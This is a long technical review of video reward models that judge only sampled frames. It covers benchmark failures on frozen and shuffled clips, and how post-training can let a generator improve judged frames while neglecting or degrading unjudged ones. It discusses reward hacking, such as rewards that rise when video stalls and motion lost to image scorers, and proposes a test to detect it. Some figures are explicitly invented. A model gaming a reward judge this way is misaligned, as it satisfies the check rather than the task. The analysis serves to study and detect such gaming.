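VideoScore reads 48 frames, so too few frames can't explain its results. A Frame Hold clip contains at most 12 different pictures, so at least 36 of the 48 frames must be repeats. The first version of VideoScore still showed no preference for the anchor. Version 1.1 preferred the stuttering clip in 60% of the pairs on which it had a preference, far more than chance would produce over roughly 870 pairs.

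**Temporal Shuffle** cuts the anchor into six segments of about 0.8 seconds each and rearranges them so that none stays in its place. Li and colleagues used the 1,000 anchors with the most movement, because frame order hardly matters in a clip where little happens. If the judges space their frames evenly, each receives at least one frame from every segment, so the frames they judge show the scrambled order. Even so, no judge in the table chose the anchor in more than 60.8% of pairs.

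Scores on other benchmarks do not reveal this weakness. Li and colleagues compared how the nine reward models ranked on Temporal Shuffle and on five published benchmarks, including two that test the understanding of time in video. The rank correlations ran from −0.15 to +0.37, and with only nine models, none of them differs reliably from zero. PickScore is the best of the eleven judges at telling a strong generator from a weak one, but only the eighth best at Temporal Shuffle. VideoReward is the best at Temporal Shuffle, but eighth at telling generators apart. A developer who picks a judge by its rank on a preference leaderboard may well pick one that ignores frame order.

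### From 4 frames to 48

The judges differ in much more than the number of frames they read, so comparing them can't show the effect of reading more frames. Li and colleagues therefore gave each judge 4, 8, 16, 32 and 48 frames of the same Frame Hold and Temporal Shuffle clips, up to the judge's limit. VideoReward, which accepts at most 32, improved the most.

| VideoReward's accuracy | 4 frames | 10 frames (default) | 32 frames |
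|---|---|---|---|
| Frame Hold | 57.7 | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Temporal Shuffle | 49.2 | 60.8 | 66.1 |

VideoReward gained 24.6 points on Frame Hold when it saw more frames. GPT-4.1 gained 18.9 points and Qwen3-VL-8B gained 16.2 between four frames and the number at which each scored best. But the average gain across all eleven judges, from four frames to the most each could take, was only 4.4 points, and VideoReward accounts for half of that. Several judges barely improved even when the frames plainly showed the stutter.

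On Temporal Shuffle, the eleven judges gained an average of 1.5 points with more frames. VideoReward's 16.9-point improvement accounts for all of that, and the other ten gained nothing on average. GPT-4.1 lost 6.6 points, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.1, and VisionReward also got worse.

Li and colleagues suggest that extra frames make repeated pictures easier to spot, while noticing a shuffle means relating frames that are far apart in time. The worked example fits the point about repeated pictures well. A judge shown four frames of a stuttering clip like the one above sees four different pictures in the right order, while a judge shown 32 sees most of the clip's nine pictures three or four times each.

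The second half is less convincing because rearranging the segments also creates at least one abrupt cut, and usually several. A judge with 48 frames receives frames from just before and just after each cut, so it can detect a problem without comparing distant frames. The judge may notice the cut but treat it as ordinary editing, and the scores don't distinguish this from missing the cut altogether.

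### Frames that were missing and faults that went unnoticed

The two sweeps point to separate causes of failure. Sometimes the frames the judge sees don't contain the evidence, as with Frame Hold at four frames. At other times the frames show the fault but the score still doesn't fall, as with most judges on Temporal Shuffle.

Changing one thing at a time can show whether a judge missed a defect because it lacked the relevant frames or because it didn't notice what they showed. If the same judge does better with more frames, it had been missing some of the evidence. If a different question or further training helps while the frames stay the same, the judge had overlooked some of what it was given. VideoReward's results on Frame Hold show both problems. Its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 82.3% as it received more frames, but at 32 frames it was still about 11 points below people, even though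 it had received the repeated frames. The size of that gap is uncertain because the human figure comes from 45 pairs.

The raters' 100% on Temporal Shuffle doesn't prove that anybody could spot the wrong order in ten still frames, because the raters watched moving clips. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) provide a closer comparison in *What's the Catch?*. They took short sequences of frames from four collections: two of simulated collisions and other physical events, one of driving scenes and one of competitive dives. Most sequences had four to eight frames, spaced at least 1 to 1.5 seconds apart in three of the four collections. They swapped two neighbouring frames in half of the test cases, then gave the model every frame of each sequence and asked whether it could find a swap.

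Five open vision-language models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing at detecting the swaps, and the best result on any collection was 57.4%. When Hradil and Sánchez Villegas replaced one frame with random noise instead, the models detected it in up to 99.6% of cases, so they were clearly processing the images. On a subset of 72 sequences per collection, people found the swaps in 75.0% to 91.7% of cases, while no model exceeded 70%. A noise frame is much more conspicuous than a swap, so the gap between the two tasks overstates how much of the models' difficulty is specific to time. Comparing models with people on the same swaps avoids this problem.

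Hradil and Sánchez Villegas then looked for easy ways to close it:

- Sequences of up to 16 frames left the detection of swaps near chance.
- Rewording the question did little, even when the prompt told the model to check each neighbouring pair in turn.
- Letting the model reason before answering helped on some collections and hurt on others.
- Swaps between very different pictures were only slightly easier to detect than swaps between similar ones.
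- Larger models did better. Accuracy rose with size in the Qwen3-VL family, particularly between 4 and 32 billion parameters, but stayed well short of accuracy on the noise frames.

When Hradil and Sánchez Villegas told Qwen3-VL-8B that there was a swap and asked where, it tended to answer "position 2" wherever the swap was. The model seems to default to that answer rather than narrowly miss the right position.

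These are small open models, and the gain from size suggests that current commercial ones would do better. But the judges used in post-training are often small too, because they have to score so many clips. VideoReward, for example, has a backbone of 2 billion parameters. A model of that size can do the task, since reward models that Li and colleagues trained on planted defects placed most shuffled clips correctly.

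### Rewards that rise when the video stalls

In a stronger case from robotics research, damaging the video raises its score. Robots can learn from rewards that a model computes from camera images. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a reward model, DiTaR, and compares it with VIPER, Diffusion Reward and ReWiND. None of them is a vision-language judge like those discussed so far. They compute a reward at each step as the video unfolds, so long gaps between judged frames can't explain their mistakes.

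The researchers took videos of robots performing tasks correctly and disturbed the sequence of frames without altering the frames themselves. The table gives the percentage change in reward, first for Bridge, a public collection of robot videos, and then for a second set of real recordings. With a good reward model, the reward should fall in every case.

| Change to the video | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER |
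|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate frames | −21.1 / −26.4 | +0.9 / +6.8 | +7.0 / +5.3 |
| Shuffled chunks | −16.8 / −9.2 | −0.7 / −2.5 | −6.0 / −11.8 |
| Looped segment | −3.5 / −1.0 | −0.6 / +7.4 | −1.7 / +0.7 |
| Backward drift | −2.4 / −1.6 | −1.1 / +7.0 | −0.5 / +0.6 |

VIPER lowers its reward when chunks of the video change places but raises it when frames repeat, so it rewards a robot for standing still. This is probably because the reward depends on how well a model trained on expert videos predicts what comes next, and a repeated frame is very easy to predict.

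ReWiND estimates how far a task has progressed. Li, Wang and colleagues tested it on a different set of disturbances. Shuffling nearby frames changed its reward by no more than 0.2%. Shuffling chunks of video lowered the reward by 15.9% on simulated videos and raised it by 19.1% on real ones.

The comparison is limited because each row of the table rests on 16 videos per collection, changes of about a percent may be noise, and DiTaR is the researchers' own method. Still, VIPER's score rises under duplication in both collections. Among the video judges, VideoScore v1.1 similarly gives higher scores to clips that freeze and jump than to the smooth originals.

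People can also give high ratings to videos in which little happens. In *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026), members of the research team rated the physical plausibility of robot clips from four generators. On the clips whose prompts stated a hidden property, such as tea as thick as molasses, the generator MAGI received the highest average rating, 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 4, but completed the requested task in only 6.7% of them. Its robots often barely moved, and a robot that doesn't touch anything has little chance to violate the laws of physics.

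### Physical plausibility

Milkey and colleagues also tested ten open vision-language models as judges of the same 439 clips. The clips last about five seconds and have 120 or 121 frames. Nearly every judge received eight frames per clip, or one every 0.7 seconds. Each judge's result is an AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen plausible clip above a randomly chosen implausible one. Random scoring gives 0.5.

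When the researchers asked only whether the video was physically plausible, the average AUC was 0.53. They then listed specific errors to look for, such as objects that pass through each other, vanish, float or move without being touched, and told the judges to ignore whether the robot succeeded. Eight of the ten judges improved. On the 320 clips without a hidden property, the AUC of Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 0.55 to 0.75 and that of InternVL3-14B from 0.51 to 0.71.

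The judge saw the same eight frames with the better question, so much of the evidence must already have been in them. This is the clearest case of a judge of generated video missing evidence in the frames it was given. By contrast, rewording the question hardly helped with the swapped frames. This may be because errors on Milkey and colleagues' list, such as a floating cup or a hand passing through a table, can be visible in a single frame, whereas detecting a swap requires comparing frames.

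Milkey and colleagues ran each test three times with different frames from every clip. The results had a standard deviation of at most 0.03 on those 320 clips, so which eight frames the judge saw made little difference to the overall ranking. It could still determine whether the judge caught a brief fault in a particular clip. They did not test more than eight frames.

There are two reasons for caution about these data. Each clip has a rating from only one source, so nobody knows how well two raters would agree. The generators also differ greatly in quality. On the 119 clips with a hidden property, scoring each clip by its generator's average rating gave an AUC of 0.72, close to the 0.76 that Qwen3-VL-32B reached with the better question. A judge could therefore raise its AUC considerably by recognising the generator, the same shortcut that Li and colleagues found in preference benchmarks.

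Commercial models have trouble with plausibility too. *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with human ratings of 1,146 videos. The correlation was 0.54 for clarity and 0.49 for causality, but only 0.37 for plausibility and 0.31 for continuity over time, where the judge's score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the human ratings. *GTASA* (2026) tested whether frontier models could tell valid from invalid videos, using 94 videos on which the human annotators had agreed completely. The models were right about 56% of the time. When asked to describe the invalid videos, they tended to leave out the inconsistencies and write as if the events made sense.

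Those two comparisons can't show whether a judge missed a defect because it didn't receive the relevant frames or because it overlooked the defect in frames it did receive, since neither varies the number of frames. Two experiments do vary it, but they measure what a generator produces with the judge's help rather than how accurate the judge is. In *VLMs are Good Teachers for Video Reasoning via Adaptive Test-Time Optimization*, the generator's score was 0.773 when the judge received 12 frames and 0.781 when it received 24. Doubling the number again to 48 raised it by only 0.001, to 0.782. The paper also describes a clip in which a pencil should turn red, but the judge overlooked a small part of the pencil that kept its old colour.

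*Diffusion-DRF* found a larger effect at low frame counts. With 49-frame clips, the trained generator's score on VBench-2.0, a broad automatic benchmark, rose from 50.83 when the judge read two frames to 54.80 with eight and 55.38 with ten. Its physics score on the benchmark also improved. The paper warns that gains may not level off in the same way for longer videos, where sparse frames may miss delayed physical effects.

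Together, the results suggest that going from two frames to ten gives the judge a lot more evidence about physics, but that beyond a couple of dozen, the judge's ability to notice errors matters more than extra frames. That threshold comes from a handful of set-ups with slow or simple events. *PhyMetric* (2026) avoids a fixed frame budget by attaching specific times to each yes/no question and showing the judge only those frames, along with a description of what the relevant physical law requires. This helps if whoever writes the question knows in advance when the fault will occur, which isn't the case for a vase that vanishes at an arbitrary moment.

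### Identity drift

There is much less evidence on identity. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed least with people on continuity over time, a criterion that is related to identity but also covers other faults. *GenVideoLens* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models can recognise AI-generated videos, includes the continuity of faces among its 15 criteria and classes it as requiring several frames. Inbasekar and colleagues chose 16 frames for their identity checks partly to keep costs down, so that number needs a test with planted changes before anyone relies on it.

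Such a test would be easy to model on IsoVRBench. A researcher could replace a person's face with another for a known number of frames, at a random point in the clip, and give the judge 4, 8, 16 and 32 frames in turn. The sampling calculation gives the highest detection rate possible. With ten evenly spaced frames, for example, the judge would see 43.6% of four-frame replacements. If it detected only 20% of all replacements, it would have missed more than half of those it was shown. If the face instead changed slowly over the whole clip, the sampled frames would include the change, so any miss would be the judge's failure to notice it.

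## What training should do to the frames the judge never reads

When a judge misses a fault in a finished clip, one clip gets the wrong grade. In post-training, the judge skips the same frames in clip after clip, and each score changes the generator a little. The effect on the skipped frames depends on how the score is used to update the generator's weights. To separate this effect from the judge's own mistakes, we assume for now that the judge perfectly grades the frames it sees. The example is still the 81-frame clip judged at frames 0, 9, 18, 27, 36, 44, 53, 62, 71 and 80.

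### Back-propagation changes unjudged frames only through shared weights

Write $g_i = \partial R/\partial v_i$ for the gradient of the score $R$ at judged frame $i$. Let $J_i = \partial v_i/\partial\theta$ describe how the pixels of frame $i$ respond to each of the generator's weights. One training step of size $\eta$ then changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_{i \in S} J_i^{\top} g_i,$$

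where $S$ is the set of judged positions. Unjudged frames add nothing to the sum because their gradients are zero. They still change, because the same weights produce every frame. For a small step, an unjudged frame $j$ changes by

$$\Delta v_j \approx J_j\,\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_{i \in S} J_j J_i^{\top} g_i.$$

The product $J_j J_i^{\top}$ is large when the weights that alter frame $i$ also alter frame $j$. If training adjusts weights that sharpen edges throughout a clip, frame 13 gets sharper along with frames 9 and 18. If it adjusts weights that affect only the frames near frame 9, frame 13 doesn't change. Frame 13 can also get worse, because no term in the sum contains the direction that would improve it.

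### Under GRPO, a hidden fault leaves the ranking unchanged

The ranking of clips under GRPO doesn't depend on the unjudged frames either. In the earlier group of four clips, with scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, suppose the clip that scored 8 turns black from frame 12 to frame 15. The judge reads frames 9 and 18, so the clip keeps its score, and training makes the whole clip more likely, including the black frames. Repairing those frames would not change any of the four advantages.

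This doesn't mean that the generator learns to produce black frames. In one group, a hidden fault may land in the best clip by chance, but over many groups such coincidences cancel out. Only a lasting association between the fault and the score has a lasting effect. To see this, imagine that training could adjust the probability of each clip $x$ separately, in proportion to $e^{\beta R(x)}$, with $\beta$ growing as training proceeds. For any property $u$ of a clip, such as the average quality of its unjudged frames, the expected value then changes at the rate

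$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[u] = \mathrm{Cov}(u, R),$$

with the covariance taken over the generator's current clips for the same prompt. Unjudged quality rises if clips with good judged frames tend to have good unjudged frames as well. It stays level if the two are unrelated and falls if they are opposed. Real training changes shared weights, so the formula is an idealisation, but the sign of the association matters in the same way.

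### Spillover, neglect and trade-off

Both arguments leave three possible outcomes for the unjudged frames:

- **Spillover:** they improve along with the judged frames.
- **Neglect:** the score no longer affects them, and they can drift without any penalty.
- **Trade-off:** they get worse because that helps the judged frames.

Improvements to the judged frames can easily spill over to the rest, since better lighting or a more accurate face usually lasts for the whole clip. Motion, however, can create a trade-off in which the judged frames improve at the expense of the others. Suppose the judge gives blurred frames low marks and the prompt asks for a person waving. The generator could hold the hand almost still around each judged frame and put most of the movement in the frames between. The judged frames would get sharper, but the wave would become jerky.

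A single number, $r$, can describe all three outcomes. When training changes the average quality of the judged frames by $d$, it changes the average quality of the unjudged frames by $r \times d$. The difference between the two groups then grows by $(1-r)\,d$, which is the judged-frame gap. In the table below, every frame starts at a quality of 60 out of 100, and training raises the ten judged frames to 70.

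| Outcome | $r$ | Judged frames | Unjudged frames | Average of all 81 | Judged-frame gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | 0.8 | 70 | 68 | 68.2 | 2 |
| Neglect | 0 | 70 | 60 | 61.2 | 10 |
| Trade-off | −0.3 | 70 | 57 | 58.6 | 13 |

The judge's score rises by the same amount in every row, even though the clip as a whole gets worse in the last one. With ten judged and 71 unjudged frames, the average falls whenever $r$ is below −10/71, or about −0.14. Readers can't identify the outcome from the gap alone, because it would also be 10 if the judged frames gained 20 points and the unjudged frames gained 10, which is spillover with $r = 0.5$. So a developer also has to report the change in the unjudged frames.

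For GRPO, the covariance formula gives a rough value of $r$ before any training. If the score follows the average quality $q_S$ of the judged frames, and $u$ is the average quality of the others, then

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u, q_S)}{\mathrm{Var}(q_S)}.$$

Suppose the overall quality of clips for the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and the quality of each frame also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over ten judged frames reduces the variance of the frame-specific part from 0.25 to 0.025, which gives $r = 1/1.025 \approx 0.98$. These numbers are invented, but training should begin with almost complete spillover because most of what separates a good clip from a bad one affects all its frames.

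The value of $r$ may fall as training continues. Once nearly every clip is good, the standard deviation of overall quality might be only 0.1. If the frame-specific variation is unchanged, $r$ becomes $0.01/0.035$, or 0.29. GRPO also keeps its updates large at this stage because it divides by the spread of the scores. Scores of 7.00, 7.01, 7.01 and 7.02 produce the same advantages as 6, 7, 7 and 8. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that this normalisation can magnify negligible differences and lead a model to overfit to them. A tiny improvement confined to the judged frames could then drive training as strongly as a large improvement in the whole clip did earlier.

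### What ties the unjudged frames to the judged ones

The generator can't separate frames that share a latent step. *Diffusion-DRF* gives a temporal compression ratio of 4 for the generator Wan2.1. *VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout, in which the first frame has its own latent step and every later step covers four frames. An 81-frame clip therefore has 1 + 80/4 = 21 latent steps.

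The ten judged frames fall into ten different latent steps, which also contain 27 of the 71 unjudged frames. Compression alone therefore ties those 27 to a judged frame. The other 11 steps hold the remaining 44 frames, none of them judged. A stride of eight or nine frames spans about two latent steps, so there is always at least one unjudged step between two judged ones. Putting a judged frame in every step would require a stride of four.

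In shorter clips, the judged frames cover a larger share of the latent steps. *Diffusion-DRF* judges ten evenly spaced frames out of 49. If these include the first and last frames, they fall in ten of the 13 latent steps, and the other three steps contain only 12 frames.

The decoder also connects frames in different latent steps. In an example from *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026), an error injected into one latent step of Wan2.1's video autoencoder also changed later frames, with a root-mean-square pixel difference of 0.05 to 0.29. When the same network processed each frame separately, the later frames didn't change. Frame 18 can therefore depend on the latent step for frames 13 to 16, and back-propagation gives that step a gradient even though the judge reads none of its frames. Training then adjusts the step to make frame 18 look better, which may or may not improve frames 13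 to 16.

This influence runs only forwards in time, because the causal decoder builds each group of frames from its own latent step and earlier ones. With a fixed stride of eight, the last judged frame is 72. The last two latent steps produce frames 73 to 80, so they do not affect any judged frame through the decoder.

The generator is a stronger reason to expect spillover. It uses the same weights for every latent step, and its temporal attention layers let each step draw on the contents of the others. Its original training on real videos also taught it to make neighbouring steps fit together. Post-training would have to override some of this to improve latent step 3 without also improving step 4.

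A penalty for moving away from the original model covers every latent step, so it is the only part of the training objective that acts directly on unjudged frames. It pulls them back towards their original quality, which limits neglect and trade-off but also slows spillover. Its strength depends on the reference model. In the GRPO runs of Li and colleagues, the reference copy was updated every ten training steps, so the penalty limited how fast the generator changed more than how far it could eventually move from the original model.

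Other kinds of anchor can delay reward hacking without preventing it. *CoRe* (2026) trained a generator against a fixed reward model that scores latents. Without an anchor, the videos blurred from about step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Adding a loss from the generator's ordinary training kept the run going to step 1,000, but a measure of movement fell from 68.06 to 27.78 while the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742. Because this reward model doesn't judge a sample of decoded frames, the experiment is evidence about anchors in general rather than about frames the judge skips.

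Varying the length of the clips helps if the sampler spreads a fixed number of frames evenly across each clip, because the judged positions then change with the length. Ten frames from a 121-frame clip fall at 0, 13, 27, 40, 53, 67, 80, 93, 107 and 120. Ten frames from an 81-frame clip also include 0, 27, 53 and 80, so the judge would still always read those four positions if training alternated between the two lengths. Varying the length makes no difference with a fixed stride of, say, 8, because the sampler reads frames 0, 8, 16 and so on in clips of any length.

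Clip length can also change after training. *SoliReward* (2025) post-trained a version of HunyuanVideo on 32-frame clips at 8 frames per second and tested it on 91-frame clips at 18 frames per second. A generator that had learned to favour certain frame positions in the short clips might not do so in the long ones, so a test on the long clips alone could miss the problem.

Finally, one score per clip carries very little information about individual frames. The standard method gives every denoising step the same final score, as the GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues explains. The generator can learn that a frame's position matters, but only from small correlations across many clips. In the invented example above, differences between individual frames initially account for just 2.4% of the variance in the score.

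The survey also covers methods that assign credit more precisely, such as TreeGRPO, which compares clips that share the first part of their denoising path. These methods identify which denoising step helped, but not which frame. But they speed up the learning of anything that raises the score (TreeGRPO trains 2.4 times as fast), so they could still make training against a frame sampler riskier.

### What lets training favour the judged positions

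A generator can treat judged frames differently only if it has information about where they are. With a fixed sampling grid and a fixed clip length, those frames stay in the same places throughout training, so the generator's position encodings supply that information. The encodings identify the latent step being processed, which the network needs to put events in order.

With a stride of eight and four frames to a latent step, the judged frames fall into steps 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, so the generator would only have to treat even and odd steps differently. With the rounded grid, they fall into a less regular sequence of steps: 0, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 14, 16, 18 and 20.

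The type of judge matters too. A judge that reads ten frames together can lower the score if a face in frame 27 doesn't match the face in frame 18. An image scorer rates each frame separately, so it doesn't reward consistency even among the frames it reads.

Direct gradients remove the protection that one score per clip provides. *Diffusion-DRF* measured how precisely such gradients locate a fault. The researchers planted blur, noise or a short freeze in parts of 200 clips and checked where the gradient was strongest. The faults took up about 10% of the video but received 25% of the gradient. With a ten-frame sampler, a fault that fell entirely between judged frames would have received none. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the advantage of gradients over a single score grew with the video's resolution, since every additional pixel carries its own feedback.

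The riskiest combination should therefore be an image scorer with direct gradients, a fixed grid and a fixed clip length. Prabhudesai and colleagues avoided it by drawing the judged frames at random, so the generator had no fixed positions to favour. GRPO with a judge that reads several frames together should begin with nearly full spillover to the unjudged frames, and any gap between judged and unjudged frames should appear late in training.

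### A test for the judged-frame gap

The following test is based on the argument above and is not a published protocol. It compares judged and unjudged frames before and after training, then checks whether any difference follows the sampling grid.

1. Make several hundred clips with the untrained generator, and record the prompts and starting noise.
2. Post-train three copies of the generator with the same judge, prompts and number of steps. The first copy uses the ordinary grid. The second uses the same grid shifted by about half a stride. The third is a control for which the sampler draws new frames at random for every group.
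3. Make the clips again with each copy, using the recorded prompts and noise.
4. Measure the quality of every frame with a tool other than the judge, and calculate the gap

$$G = (\bar q_{\text{judged}} - \bar q_{\text{unjudged}})_{\text{after}} - (\bar q_{\text{judged}} - \bar q_{\text{unjudged}})_{\text{before}}.$$

5. Let the judge score every clip twice, once on the original grid and once on the shifted one.

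The last step takes the least work and needs no new measuring tool. If the score has risen as much on the shifted grid as on the original, the improvement has spread to frames that the judge never read in training, but if it has risen only on the original grid, it hasn't. Dividing the gain on the shifted grid by the gain on the original grid estimates $r$. This check can't detect flaws that the judge misses, which is why the fourth step uses a different tool.

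Latent compression is the main confound. *Improved Video VAE for Latent Video Diffusion Model* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first frame of each four-frame group usually comes out worse than the rest, which causes flicker. With a stride of eight, every judged frame after frame 0 is the last in its group, so the judged frames would probably look better than the average unjudged frame even before training.

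Averaging over more clips won't remove this pattern, because it starts at the same frame in every clip. Sun and colleagues measured how well its timing agreed between clips, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), and clips from Wan2.1 scored 0.99. Subtracting the gap measured before training removes the pattern only if its strength stays the same. But the pattern gets stronger in clips with more movement, and post-training can easily change how much things move.

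Shifting the comparison frames by exactly four frames solves most of this, because it keeps every frame at the same place within its group. Four is also close to half of the nine-frame stride, which is 4.5 frames.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged frame | 9 | 18 | 27 | 36 | 44 | 53 | 62 | 71 |
| Comparison frame | 13 | 22 | 31 | 40 | 48 | 57 | 66 | 75 |
| Place in its group of four | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 4th | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

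All eight comparison frames lie in latent steps that contain no judged frame, so they should show any neglect most clearly. But the shift has to match the generator. Sun and colleagues found an eight-frame pattern in Kling 3.0 and one of about five frames in Wan 2.6, probably because of a conversion from 24 to 30 frames per second. For those generators, comparing the copies trained on different grids is safer than using matched frames.

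The table leaves out frames 0 and 80 because the first has its own latent step and the last has no later frame to lead into. Both are judged frames in the rounded grid, so they make up a fifth of the frames in the judged average and don't enter the unjudged one.

The random-frame copy has its own confound. In *Reward-Forcing* (2026), scoring random frames with an image scorer lowered motion by more than ten percentage points compared with scoring only the last frame. The paper attributes this to the scorer, which responds to texture and doesn't measure movement. The difference should be smaller between two copies that are both scored on ten frames, but it could still affect the comparison. Random frames also vary in their spacing, so a judge that reads several together receives different information about motion. A better control keeps the regular spacing and shifts the whole grid by a random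 number of frames. All clips in a GRPO group must use the same frame positions, or the sampler will create differences in score.

The measurements should use frames taken straight from the decoder, because Sun and colleagues found that some video codecs and frame-rate conversions add regular patterns. Each copy also needs more than one training run, because three runs of *Diffusion-DRF* that differed only in their random seed scored between 55.22 and 55.72 on VBench-2.0.

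To cover flicker and jumps, a second version of the test should measure the 80 pairs of adjacent frames, of which 18 include a judged frame and 62 don't. A generator that sharpened only the judged frames would also produce a new kind of flicker, with sharpness rising and falling about every nine frames. The judge would miss this flicker because it sees only the sharpened frames.

### A worked example with invented numbers

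Suppose that a developer runs the test on 200 clips and measures frame quality from 0 to 100. All the figures below are invented.

| Generator | Frames 9, 18, … 71 | Frames 13, 22, … 75 | Difference | Gap compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0 | 69.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Trained on the ordinary grid | 76.0 | 73.4 | 2.6 | +2.4 |
| Trained on the shifted grid | 73.5 | 75.9 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
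| Trained on random frames | 74.9 | 74.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Training on the ordinary grid improved the judged frames by 6.0 points and the comparison frames by 3.6, so the spillover was incomplete ($r = 0.6$). The gap changes sign when the grid moves and almost vanishes with random frames, which suggests that the sampler causes it. If latent compression were the cause, all three copies would show a similar gap.

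For the copy trained on the ordinary grid, the judge's own score rises from 6.50 to 7.10 on the original positions but only from 6.50 to 6.86 on the shifted ones, so the gain on the shifted positions is again 0.6 times the gain on the original ones.

Chance variation between clips is unlikely to explain the 2.4-point gap. If the difference between judged and comparison frames has a standard deviation of 3 points across clips, its average over 200 clips has a standard error of about 0.21. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of at most 0.30, which is one-eighth of the gap. The developer would still have to repeat the training runs to measure how much the results vary between runs.

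If all 71 unjudged frames behave like the comparison frames, training on the ordinary grid improves the average frame by 3.9 points, and training on random frames improves it by 5.0. A developer who relied on the judge's score at the usual ten positions would still choose the generator trained on the ordinary grid, because its frames at those positions improved by 6.0 points instead of 4.9.

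## What has been seen in generators trained on such judges

Since 2023, several groups have trained video generators against judges that see only some of each clip's frames. No group designed its experiment to compare judged frames with unjudged ones. But the groups chose the judged frames in different ways, and most report what got worse as well as what improved, so their results are enough to check parts of the argument about spillover, neglect and trade-off.

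### Image scorers and the loss of motion

In *InstructVideo*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) post-trained ModelScopeT2V, which generates clips of only 16 frames. Their judge was HPSv2, an image scorer trained on human comparisons of 430,000 image pairs, and they passed its gradient back into the generator. At first they scored the frames densely, and motion became less continuous. They then divided each clip into four segments of four frames, scored one random frame from each segment and used the average of the four scores as the reward.

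The clips still had two faults, which the researchers call structural twitching and colour jittering. They blamed the equal weights, and their remedy was to weight each rating by the frame's distance from the middle of the clip. At their default setting, frame $k$ has the weight

$$w_k = e^{-|k-8|}.$$

Frame 8 therefore has a weight of 1, its two neighbours have 0.37 each, and frame 0 has 0.0003. Each frame is equally likely to be drawn from its segment, so frames 7, 8 and 9 carry 80% of the expected weight. The first four and last four frames, half the clip, together carry less than 2%.

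Motion suffered most in the dense version, where the judge scored the most frames, and the final version relies almost entirely on three frames out of 16. Motion probably suffered because an image scorer does not measure it. A frame in which a running dog's legs blur may get a lower rating than a sharp picture of the same dog standing. Dense scoring rewards every frame for how good it looks on its own, and no part of the reward depends on whether consecutive frames fit together. The generator can raise this reward by making frames that hardly differ, which reduces motion, or by improving each frame in a slightly different way, which causes jitter.

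ModelScopeT2V is also unusually prone to jitter. Its encoder compresses frames in height and width but not in time, so each frame has its own latent step and the generator can change one frame without changing its neighbours. This kind of jitter should be less common in newer generators, where a latent step covers about four frames.

There is a complication in the comparison between dense and sparse scoring. Random sampling leaves no frame permanently unjudged. Write $r(x_k)$ for the rating of frame $k$ and $g(i)$ for the frame drawn from segment $i$. Averaged over all possible draws, the reward is

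$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} r(x_{g(i)})\right] = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} r(x_k),$$

which is the average rating of all 16 frames. On average, the sparse version with equal weights therefore pushes the generator in the same direction as the dense one. The difference is that each update reflects only four frames, so the updates are noisier and training probably makes slower progress. This would explain why sparse scoring damaged motion less but didn't remove the jitter. The central weights are the first change that alters what the generator is trained towards.

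Yuan and colleagues report that the final version made clearer and more colourful clips without losing fluid motion. They measured progress with HPSv2 itself, applied only to the first frame of each segment, so jitter between those frames couldn't lower the score.

The same reasoning applies to VADER, Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, which decodes and scores only randomly chosen frames, so the whole clip is again judged by those frames alone. Yet the researchers saw neither identical nor incoherent frames, and it's unclear why their results were better. Both groups passed the gradient through only the last denoising step and trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

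To keep longer clips consistent, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a different kind of reward. They made the generator Stable Video Diffusion produce clips three times its usual length by feeding its last frame back in as the start of the next stretch. This worked badly at first because the generator had never trained on its own output. The clips became more coherent after they trained it with a reward from V-JEPA, a model that scores how well the frames in a set predict one another. That reward can detect a jump between the frames it receives, but it may also favour clips in which little happens, as VIPER did with the motionless robots.

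### One judged frame at the end of the clip

*Reward-Forcing* compares two choices of which frames to judge, using the same generator for both. The generator is a version of Wan2.1 that makes a clip in chunks, each based on the chunks before it. The researchers first trained it on 1,400 denoising paths recorded from the original model. At that stage, its clips moved consistently but had little texture. All further training used direct gradients from ImageReward, a model that scores images.

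Scoring random frames instead of only the last one cut the measure of motion by more than ten percentage points. By the argument above, random frames stand in for the whole clip, so the comparison is between scoring every frame and scoring one. The result agrees with what Yuan and colleagues found when they concentrated the weight in the middle. The paper that reported the drop says that supervising more frames encourages static content. It suggests that the last frame works well because it comes at the end of a chain of chunks. That explanation wouldn't apply to a generator that makes all its frames together.

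The experiment also provides the clearest sign of spillover. These are the scores on VBench before and after the training with ImageReward:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 73.27 | 85.91 |
| Match to the prompt | 50.81 | 80.97 |
| Total | 68.77 | 84.92 |

VBench's quality score combines measures such as aesthetic quality, flicker and smoothness of motion. A better last frame alone could hardly raise it by 12.6 points, so the unjudged frames must have improved too. They did so even though the set-up has most of the features that should make a generator likely to neglect them: an image scorer, direct gradients and a fixed position for the judged frame.

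Two circumstances favoured spillover here. The generator began without fine texture anywhere in the clip, so a change that added texto the last frame was useful in every other frame. The same network also makes every chunk, so it is hard for it to learn to draw fur or grass only at the end. A generator that already produces good texture has less to gain from such changes. The size of the spillover is unknown because the VBench scores don't separate the last frame from the others. The paper attributes occasional inconsistencies in its clips to the small amount of supervision from the original model. An image scorer that reads only one frame would not correct them.

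When the judge is an image scorer, then, skipping frames may be an advantage, because the skipped frames keep the motion that the generator learned from real videos, while the judged frames lose some of it. When the judge can assess motion, skipping frames should be a disadvantage, because the judge could have helped to correct them.

### More frames for a judge that compares them

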